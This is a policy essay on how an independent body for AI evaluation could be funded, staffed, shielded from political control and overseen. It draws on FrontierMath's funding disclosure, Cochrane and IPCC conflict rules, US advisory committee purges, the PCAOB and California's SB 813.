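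In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, original mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

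In January 2025, Epoch admitted that it had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about its partnership with OpenAI. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch also said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. It promised that in future projects it would tell contributors about funding and data access from the start, and it prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

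In December 2024, readers had to judge OpenAI's striking score without knowing that the company had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a company can have good reasons to pay for a hard test of its own models. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 per cent of the problems. Different settings, less computing power and a changed set of problems may explain much of the gap between the two scores.

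The 50 held-back problems are an improvement, but they can reveal only a large leak. If a model solves about 25 per cent of problems, its score on 50 of them has a standard error of 6 percentage points. The gap between that score and its score on 250 other problems would have to be about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A standing body that accepts a developer's money for a benchmark should keep all the solutions to itself and refuse any contract that stops it from naming the funder on the day work begins.

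## Appointments, conflicts of interest and political control

A body that takes no money from developers can still appoint people who used to work for them, own their shares or hope to be hired by them. The government that created the body can also replace its members or ask to see findings before publication. These threats need different protections, because a ban on owning shares won't stop a minister from interfering. In 2025 a US cabinet secretary dismissed an entire advisory committee, citing its members' conflicts of interest.

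### Cochrane's two-thirds rule

Cochrane bars people from writing a review if they work for a company with a stake in the treatments, or hold or have applied for a patent on one of them. Its *Conflict of Interest policy* (2020) requires the first author, the last author and at least two-thirds of the team to have no other financial ties relevant to the review. Cochrane also forbids some kinds of sponsorship and requires authors to declare relevant non-financial interests.

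Cochrane's older rule required only a majority of a review's authors to be free of financial ties. Its *CoI Recommendations Paper* proposed raising this to two-thirds for reviews registered after January 2020, and requiring the last author, as well as the first, to have no such ties. In a team of 12, this raised the minimum only from seven to eight. The change for last authors may have mattered more, since they often lead the research group.

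Cochrane authors declare their ties when they register a review's title, before anyone knows the results. A team that fails the conflict-of-interest test can therefore replace a member without anyone suspecting that the findings were the reason. But Cochrane relies heavily on self-reporting. A check of the 260 reviews in its first six issues of 2019 found that 133 had an author who was also an editor in the group responsible for the review. Such authors must declare this and confirm that they took no part in the editing, but only 5 of the 133 reviews complied.

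A standing body for AI should have staff check members' declarations of interests against public records, such as patents, staff pages and lists of grants. It should also decide in advance what to do if a member has left out an interest. If that member voted on a finding, the others could vote again without them and publish both results.

### The IPCC's confidential forms

The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) covers the panel's leaders, the authors responsible for its reports, the review editors and the professional staff who support them. Someone with a conflict normally has to resolve it or step aside, though the IPCC can make an exception for a person whose contribution is unique. The policy sets no quota for people with conflicts.

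The IPCC's conflict of interest committee consists of the elected members of its Executive Committee and two legal experts appointed by two UN agencies. Most of its members are therefore IPCC leaders who are themselves subject to the conflict of interest policy. Under the rules the IPCC (2012) adopted, two-thirds of the committee must attend, including at least one of the legal experts, and members should reach consensus.

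Cochrane and the IPCC differ most on whether declarations of interest are public. Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy*, a separate document for its groups, covers staff and core volunteers, whose yearly declarations are public. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends, according to its *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024). An IPCC task group had found that the rules international organisations apply to salaried staff were unsuitable for volunteer scientists and might stop some from taking part.

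For AI, Cochrane's openness seems better, at least for anyone who votes on a finding. A former employer is usually easy to find online anyway, and the body could protect some privacy by publishing share values in broad bands.

### What a strict bar would do to the pool

Many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them at the companies that build them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and has written that she sold all her equity in it to reduce real or apparent conflicts. She also signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left, though she doubts that OpenAI could enforce it. A declaration form should therefore ask about both shares and contracts that limit what a person may say.

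Suppose 200 people in the world could competently judge a test for dangerous capabilities. In the past four years, 150 of them have worked for a frontier developer, owned its shares or received funding from it. One in five people in each group is willing to serve, which gives 10 candidates without ties and 30 with them. For a third of the 30, the tie ended more than a year ago. The body needs a panel of 12:

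| Rule | Eligible candidates | Can the body fill the panel? |
|---|---|---|
| No ties in the past four years | 10 | No |
| No ties in the past year | 20 | Yes |
| Two-thirds of the panel free of ties for four years | 10 for any seat, 30 for up to four seats | Yes, with two untied candidates to spare |
| Disclosure only | 40 | Yes, but a random panel would have nine members with ties |

The numbers are invented, but a strict ban on industry ties will fail in the same way wherever most experts come from the industry. The two-thirds rule only just works in this example, and it would also fail if three of the ten candidates without industry ties dropped out.

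The journal PNAS also looks back four years, but only to decide which ties authors must disclose, treating competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months before submission (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). A four-year bar on taking part seems too long for AI. A developer with one major release every two months would release 24 models in that time, and a former employee's inside knowledge would be badly out of date.

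AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is by contrast too lenient. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. One of the evaluators in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was talking to the company about a job, yet "No" could still be a truthful answer. Outsiders know about the talks because METR disclosed them. But the body should forbid job talks during an assessment, because evaluators can avoid them much more easily than they can change their past.

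Ties to competitors are harder to deal with. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI company, in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, an investor could gain from a bad report on its rival. There are only a few frontier developers and they all compete, so a rule against ties to any competitor would exclude nearly as many people as a rule against ties to any developer.

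In a useful compromise, American heart associations let a panellist with a tie to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. In the example, the body could appoint eight voting members without ties and invite any number of former developer employees to explain how the models work.

The pool of experts also depends on the question. To judge the labour ministry's benefit-claims system, a panel needs statisticians, welfare lawyers and experienced caseworkers, and few of them will have worked for an AI developer. The body could apply Cochrane's rule strictly in such cases and make exceptions only for the handful of subjects where it can't find anyone else.

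### Shared friends and a shared outlook

Evaluators with no shares or job offers may still be close to the people they assess. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links of this kind across the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He judges the result by METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every potential conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He also asks how people would feel about similar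 links between oil companies and the groups that assess them.

These links don't show that anybody changed a finding, and METR has published conclusions that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic. Like reliance on a single donor, the links are more likely to affect which risks evaluators look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Kalkar and colleagues fear both industry and ideological capture, and list political and ideological conflicts among the problems that still need research.

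AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. These are good reasons to have some of them on a panel, but not to fill it with them, because the tenth person from the same circle adds much less than the first.

Cochrane has debated the role of specialist doctors in its reviews. *Cochrane's plans to update its COI policy* describes specialist knowledge as important to a review team, but expresses scepticism about teams made up only of specialists who have published widely on the treatment, even if they have no financial ties. A team without any specialists might miss what matters to patients.

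The IPCC's policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from strongly held views, and deals with strong views by balancing the team rather than excluding people. The standing body should do the same. Nobody should lose a seat for believing that AI is very dangerous or that the danger is exaggerated. But a panel of 12 people who all hold the same view is unbalanced, and declaration forms won't reveal that.

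### The US centre and the White House

Governments that buy AI systems or have large developers at home may also want particular findings.

The clearest AI case is CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Two former officials gave the account anonymously to protect current staff.

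Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from the news site The Information in October about a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

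The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that President Trump had formally established his "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

The centre was already weak. It fired one director within days of hiring him in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months without giving a public reason (Collins, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). The head of its parent institute has since been acting director. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has. Its budget would pay for only 40 people at the $250,000 each assumed earlier. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

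Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The centre stopped publishing before reports of the new arrangement appeared, but the commerce secretary had apparently invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre as early as April.

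A president needs quick access to what the government knows about dangerous models, and the centre could brief him without being under his direction. Problems arise when the people he directs also decide what the public may read.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft federal bill from June that would have the centre license the evaluators that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. Another bill, from July, would give licensing to the Commerce Department. If the White House controlled the licences, it could influence private evaluators too, because they would know it could put them out of business.

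### Two health committees

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US government on who should get which vaccines. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, saying persistent conflicts of interest had plagued the committee. But members had been declaring their ties and abstaining from votes on the vaccines concerned. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of them well-known critics of vaccination policy.

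In December 2025 the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. In March 2026, nine months after the dismissals, a federal judge suspended the appointments of most of the new members and put the committee's votes on hold. Ruling in a case brought by medical organisations, he found that the government had probably broken the law on advisory committees, which requires a fair balance of views.

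A vague conflict-of-interest rule can thus serve as an excuse for a purge. An exact rule makes this harder because the minister has to name the member, the tie and the vote it affected, whereas Kennedy made one accusation against 17 people.

The Preventive Services Task Force, made up of 16 volunteer experts, recommends screening tests and preventive medicines. Most private insurers must cover the services it recommends most strongly, at no cost to the patient. Its members should by law be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. Braidwood Management, a company that objected to covering drugs that prevent HIV, argued that people with so much power needed the Senate's approval.

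On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three, because the health secretary can remove members at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. The members are therefore his subordinates, so the Senate need not confirm them. The ruling preserved the free coverage but confirmed that a politician controls the task force. Within two weeks Kennedy postponed its July meeting, and it did not meet again that year.

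A standing body for AI could face the same trade-off. If the law required buyers or regulators to follow its findings, an American court might insist that someone answerable to the president supervise it. Ministers could ignore findings that were only advice, but they would have a weaker claim to control them.

### What Slaughter changed

American law used to offer stronger protection. Since 1935 the Supreme Court had let Congress bar presidents from removing the heads of certain commissions without a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without alleging one. She sued, and the Court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

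Congress can still pass a law saying that officials may be removed only for cause, but the president need not follow it at an agency like the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates companies and enforces rules against them. A body that only publishes standards and summaries might have a better case in court for keeping this protection, but one that licensed evaluators or fined developers would be much more like the commission.

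The Federation of American Scientists expects *Slaughter* to greatly erode neutral, technical oversight by independent agencies. It also cites *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The Federation's proposed clearinghouse would leave testing to private auditors, but a president could still control the clearinghouse itself.

### Six protections

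| Protection | ACIP | Preventive Services Task Force | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, overlapping terms | Had them, and lost everyone at once | Has them, but members can't do much without meetings | Might have given the centre a lasting director |
| Removal only for cause | Would have required a case against each member | The Court relied on its absence | Doubtful since *Slaughter* |
| Nomination by several parties | Would have ruled out eight replacements in two days | Would slow a takeover, but not a postponement | Would make a loyal replacement harder to install |
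| Cooling-off periods | No help | No help | No help against the White House |
| Open minutes | Showed the public what changed | Nothing to record without a meeting | Would reveal who asked for what |
| A seat outside government | The minister couldn't have dismissed anyone | Free coverage would need another legal basis | The centre could publish without permission |

*Terms.* If members' terms end at regular intervals, a government fills half the seats in half the length of a term. A government that lasts four years therefore stays short of a majority only if terms are at least eight years long. With nine members on nine-year terms, one leaving each year, it would appoint four. ACIP's terms lasted up to four years. When the health department announced the dismissals, it complained that the administration would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to appoint a majority. The delay created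 by overlapping terms thus became a reason to dismiss every member, so such terms also need a rule on removal.

A minister, the legislature, the national science academies and a group of consumer and claimants' organisations could each choose three of the body's 12 members, so that no two of them together would choose a majority. In the United States, the Constitution limits who may appoint federal officers. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down the appointment system for the Federal Election Commission, under which congressional leaders chose some of the members. Congress could still require the president to consider a list from the academies, or set the body up outside the government.

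Cooling-off periods did nothing in the three government cases because they are designed to address ties to companies. A body could extend them to politics by excluding anyone who had worked for the responsible minister in the past two years. It could also bar departing members for a year from joining a developer they had assessed, as with the bank examiners mentioned earlier.

The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices met in public. This did not protect its members from dismissal, but it let doctors and reporters see how the new committee reached its decisions. A fixed publication deadline would be even more useful for the standing body. If it had to put every finding online within 14 days of the vote, outsiders could spot a missing one as easily as an overdue registry entry, and somebody would have to explain it. The body should also log each request from a minister or developer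 to change or delay a report.

The United States already has a model for an independent body outside government. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds studies comparing medical treatments, is by law a non-profit corporation and not a government agency. The head of Congress's audit office appoints most of its board, and a president can't simply fire the board. Congress could still abolish the institute or cut off its funding, but it would have to do so openly.

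Spreading the body across several countries protects it from control by any one government. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. He could withdraw American support but could not dismiss the IPCC's authors, and other countries carried on with the next assessment.

The disadvantage for AI is that most leading developers are in the United States or China and can refuse access to a body based elsewhere, as Anthropic refused the British institute in September. An international body would probably need offices in those countries and copies of its tests and records abroad, so that closing one office would not stop publication.

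## Dividing powers and overseeing the body itself

A body that is independent of funders and ministers can still be a poor judge of its own work. Assigning standards, registry checks and summaries to separate institutions would reduce this problem but would also slow every correction.

### Joining the jobs or splitting them

The main argument for joining the three jobs is that each produces information the others need. If 40 of 200 registry entries on benefit-claims systems have error rates calculated from the wrong total, the standard's instructions are probably unclear. Reviewers who search for studies of what happened to wrongly flagged claimants, and find none, can ask the colleagues who maintain the standard to make evaluators record appeals. If separate institutions did these jobs, that would take a formal request rather than a conversation, and the recipient could put it off.

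One argument for splitting the three jobs between separate bodies is that people defend what they have written. Someone who spent a year on a definition will tend to think that an evaluator who misread it was careless. The summary writers may also trust tests that follow the house standard more than tests that don't, even when the standard is the problem. Authors sometimes correct themselves, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within the year, but nobody could have forced the company to do it. Another argument is that if one body does all three jobs, anyone who gains control of it controls them all.

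Kalkar and colleagues base their scheme for independent evaluation on four principles:

- Findings are evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about them.
- Those who set the rules don't apply them.
- Those who apply the rules don't police themselves.
- Those who pay for evaluations don't control them.

A body that did all three jobs would break the rule that no body should apply rules it wrote itself. But following the principles strictly requires many institutions. In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, a single contested evaluation could involve a standards body, an institution that validates methods, a certifier of evaluators, an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator and an expert panel. They acknowledge that many of these don't exist yet.

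### One disputed entry

Suppose an evaluator reports in an entry that the benefit-claims system wrongly flags 6 per cent of honest claimants. The claimants' charity objects that the evaluator counted only people whose payments stopped, not those whose payments were late. Including them raises the figure to 11 per cent. The standard doesn't define "flagged", and 14 other entries have the same gap. The timings below are invented and use the eight-week revision from the earlier example.

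| Step | One body | Three institutions |
|---|---|---|
| A checker marks the entry as disputed | Week 1 | Week 1 |
| The standard's authors agree that the wording is unclear | Week 1 | Week 5 |
| The 14 other entries get a warning | Week 2 | Week 6 |
| A new definition takes effect | Week 9 | Week 13 |
| The plain summary changes | Week 10 | Week 16 |

The joined body is six weeks faster, but that assumes the authors admit the fault. They could instead insist that "flagged" obviously included late payments and blame the evaluator. The body would then correct one entry, leave the standard unchanged and never check the other 14. A separate registry has no reason to protect the standard, so it is more likely to attribute the fault correctly.

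A compromise would keep one body but split it into three offices with separate heads and a shared log of faults. An outside panel would settle disputes that depend on the wording of a standard within two weeks, and the new definition would then take effect in week 11. The people who wrote the definition would not decide whether the evaluator had broken it, and the checker who first accepted the entry would not hear the complaint. The supplier could not delay the correction by withholding a fee. The ministry would decide whether 11 per cent is too many.

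This seems enough for a body that can only correct and flag entries. The case for full separation is much stronger if the body can also put an evaluator out of business, because an evaluator that depends on the body's approval will hesitate to criticise its standards.

### The PCAOB's powers and record

American audit oversight is a long-running test of the joined design. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The five-member board writes the standards for audits of listed companies, inspects audit firms and punishes those who break the rules. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine a firm, bar a person from working for one, or revoke a firm's registration, which the firm needs to audit listed companies. The main check on the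 board is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints its members, approves its standards and budget, and hears appeals against its penalties.

In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that firms had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits examined. In 2024 the figure fell to 39 per cent overall and to 20 per cent at the four largest firms. Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, and an auditor with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion, so these figures aren't error rates for all audits. The public reports show investors how often a firm falls short but don't name the companies whose audits were deficient. Criticism of a firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

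An AI overseer should be more open than this. If the labour ministry learned that its evaluator had done a third of its work badly, the ministry would need to know whether that third included the benefit-claims test.

The PCAOB's early record also weakens the argument that standards stay up to date when the same body sets them and inspects audits. In 2003 it adopted the profession's own standards as a stopgap, and about twenty years later many were still in force. Its inspectors were finding weak audits throughout that time, so the board had the information it needed, but it had no deadline for acting on it.

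The PCAOB was also slow to punish audit firms. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously defective audits that inspectors had found at the four largest firms since the board began. The board had brought 18 cases against these firms and fined them $6.5 million in total. One of them, KPMG, had used current and former PCAOB employees to obtain confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and improved its files before the inspectors arrived. It paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 over this and over cheating in training exams. A standing body that keeps test questions secret could suffer a similar leak.

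Under a new chair, Erica Williams, the board rewrote many of the old standards, and its fines passed $35 million in 2024. Audit firms and some SEC commissioners then complained that it was moving too fast. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC. Congress dropped the provision after the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. Williams resigned in July at the request of the SEC's chair, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members.

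The SEC can do this because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that it may remove PCAOB board members at will. The SEC had already dismissed a chair in 2021, under a Democratic president. The PCAOB is still a separate body, but its budget is smaller and its leadership changes with the SEC's. Government approval of an overseer's standards is a useful check, but a government that can replace the overseer's members at will can decide how strict it is.

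### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would give final approval to its standards. They also want it to be able to innovate as fast as a private company.

Standards that need government approval are hard to update quickly. The PCAOB had to get the SEC's approval for new standards, and it kept some old ones for two decades. One solution would be to have a new standard take effect automatically after 30 days unless the government rejects it in that time and publishes its reasons.

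Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly assesses particular systems | Best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
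| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and covers more systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help a buyer who now sees only the word "audited". An AAL-1 report on the benefit-claims system would mean that the auditor mostly took the developer's records as given. But the level describes only how closely the auditor looked, and a minister could easily take AAL-2 to mean that the system performed better. A report should therefore print the level and the result side by side.

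An auditor with deep access can still do bad work, so audit quality needs to be measured separately from access. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how many audits take place and how good they are. This analysis could start before any law creates an overseer, but the AI companies' money should go through a pool, like the money for evaluations.

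Two good measures of an auditor's work would be the share of planted faults it finds and the share of its findings that a random rerun confirms. A count of later incidents is less useful on its own, because an auditor could lower it by refusing to work on risky systems.

In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the overseer would examine some evaluations chosen at random, some with high stakes and some that had drawn complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections, or judge it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to pay for new analysis or tests. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments while the overseer reviewed its status. The overseer should publish the results of the randomly chosen cases separately so that they give a general error rate, which the PCAOB's percentages do not.

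### How California dropped its commission

California nearly created such a body in 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of the bill's versions, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

| Version | Who approves evaluators | Who writes the standards | What approval or an audit is worth in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | The Attorney General, for three years at a time | Private organisations, in plans the Attorney General approves | Courts presume that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, unless someone proves otherwise |
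| January 2026 | A new commission | Mainly the evaluators, with the commission looking for gaps | No special status |
| July 2026 | A state agency, by the commission's criteria | A seven-member commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | No new body | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The January version came closest to joining the three jobs. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the commission's tasks, including comparing standards and testing methods, keeping a public registry of IVOs, publishing findings, and advising the governor, the legislature and state agencies. The registry would have listed evaluators rather than results, but a later law could have extended it.

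By July the commission was to write two sets of standards, one for meeting state law and a stricter one for systems that go well beyond it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records that the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, liked having the commission write standards and independent auditors apply them. Encode, another AI policy group, wanted the legislature to choose some of the members, because the governor would have appointed five of the seven. The bill's author agreed to give the legislature two appointments.

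The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and cybersecurity. This is true, but it supports creating specialist working groups, which the committee also suggested, rather than having no commission.

The legislature removed the commission in August, probably in the amendments of the 24th, judging by the order of the versions and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Six days later, the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6.

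By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for IVOs, set application requirements, and write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could test the same system differently and get results that can't be compared. The agency must review its criteria "regularly", with no fixed interval.

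The procedures for withdrawing a designation must take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misstatements in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate records
- lapses in cybersecurity
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

These are sensible grounds, but the act leaves the rest of the process to the agency. It sets no deadline for a decision, creates no special appeal, and doesn't settle what happens to reports that an IVO issued before losing its designation. If the labour ministry had relied on such a report, it would need to know whether the report still counted, so the agency should publish a list of affected reports with each withdrawal. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bill in Ohio would also let the state revoke a licence when an evaluator's methods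 become obsolete. California should add this ground to its procedures, because an IVO could honestly follow an outdated method for years.

Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year on its methods, changes to its application, and changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. It doesn't have to report how often its findings turned out to be wrong, so legislators won't learn from these reports how well it performs.

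Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection runs a voluntary pilot. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to take part.

### Accreditors that check each other

Buyers who can't judge an evaluator may look for an accreditation mark. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says accreditation is the first infrastructure he would build, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Good firms like his would benefit, but so would the ministry. Accreditation also raises the question of who checks the accreditor.

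In established fields, accreditation bodies oversee one another through *peer evaluation*. About every four years, a team from other countries' bodies reads a body's files, interviews its staff and watches them assess a laboratory or certifier. The team checks what it finds against ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. The body has to correct any faults, and a committee of its peers then decides whether other countries should keep recognising its accreditations. That recognition saves a laboratory from needing a new accreditation in every country where it has customers. EU law requires national accreditation bodies to undergo peer evaluation and forbids them to compete with one another. In the United States, several accreditors compete for customers, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

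Peer reviewers are good at noticing a missing procedure, but they have rarely given each other failing grades. Before the PCAOB existed, large American audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls every three years. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its review by Deloitte. It seems no large firm ever failed one of these reviews. The reviewers knew other large firms would soon be reviewing them, and they had much the same training and habits as the people they were judging.

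This would be worse in AI because the field is so small. If five countries accredited AI evaluators and each review team came from three of the other four, accreditors would regularly review the same people who reviewed them. Each team should therefore include outsiders, such as a statistician from another field and someone from a consumer organisation. It should also have a few of the accredited evaluators' tests rerun, because an accreditor whose paperwork is in order can still accredit firms that get the wrong answers.

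### Appeals, error rates and a closing date

Adding more overseers can't solve the problem completely. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?*, "There is no last checker, only the next one". They propose a small body with a much narrower job than any discussed so far. It would read AI companies' public answers to three questions: who inside the company can stop a dangerous project, who outside checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it. It would judge only whether each answer contains a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). It would not test models, write standards or certify safety.

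Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could gain if the idea caught on. But their rules for holding the body to account would also suit a larger body. A company would see a judgement before publication, and the body would print the company's reply unchanged beside it. Every year the body would publish a statement of its funding, decisions and mistakes.

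A company can disagree publicly in a reply, but only an appeal can change the decision. The standing body should let both the company concerned and outsiders appeal. A supplier will contest the rejection of its entry. It won't complain if a checker accepts an error in its favour, but the claimants' charity might.

Appeals alone can't show how often the body is wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions in a year, and the panel hears 20 appeals and upholds 8. That is 40 per cent of the appeals and 0.8 per cent of the decisions. Neither figure is the error rate, because most people who lose don't appeal and nobody objects to most mistaken approvals. If outsiders instead recheck 200 randomly chosen decisions and find 6 wrong, the estimated error rate is about 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 6 per cent. The body should publish this estimate every year and list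 wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

The body should also record when it decides not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Swiss bank Credit Suisse. Its supervisor had worried about the bank for years and used many of its supervisory powers, but never the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. If the body recorded why it decided against issuing each warning it considered, later reviewers could judge those decisions.

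Outside reviews can find faults in how a whole organisation works. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed the IPCC after one of its reports wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The reviewers recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, among other changes, and the IPCC adopted one. But the review happened only because the mistake became a public embarrassment. A standing body should be reviewed every four years, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and someone outside it should choose the reviewers.

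Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that their body dissolve if no AI laboratory or investment fund takes part within two years. This would prevent an unused institution from remaining as an excuse not to create a better one. But the rule has a serious flaw for a body that assesses companies, because the companies could close it by refusing to take part. If even one joined, the body would survive no matter how little anyone used its work.

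A better test is whether the intended readers use what the body produces. The body might have to close after five years unless outside reviewers counted at least 20 public buyers or regulators that had relied on its standards, registry or summaries in a decision. Closure should not depend on a vote in parliament, since ministers could then threaten the body before every renewal. The rules should also name an institution to take over the registry and test archive, so that a ministry could still look up the evidence for a system it had already bought.
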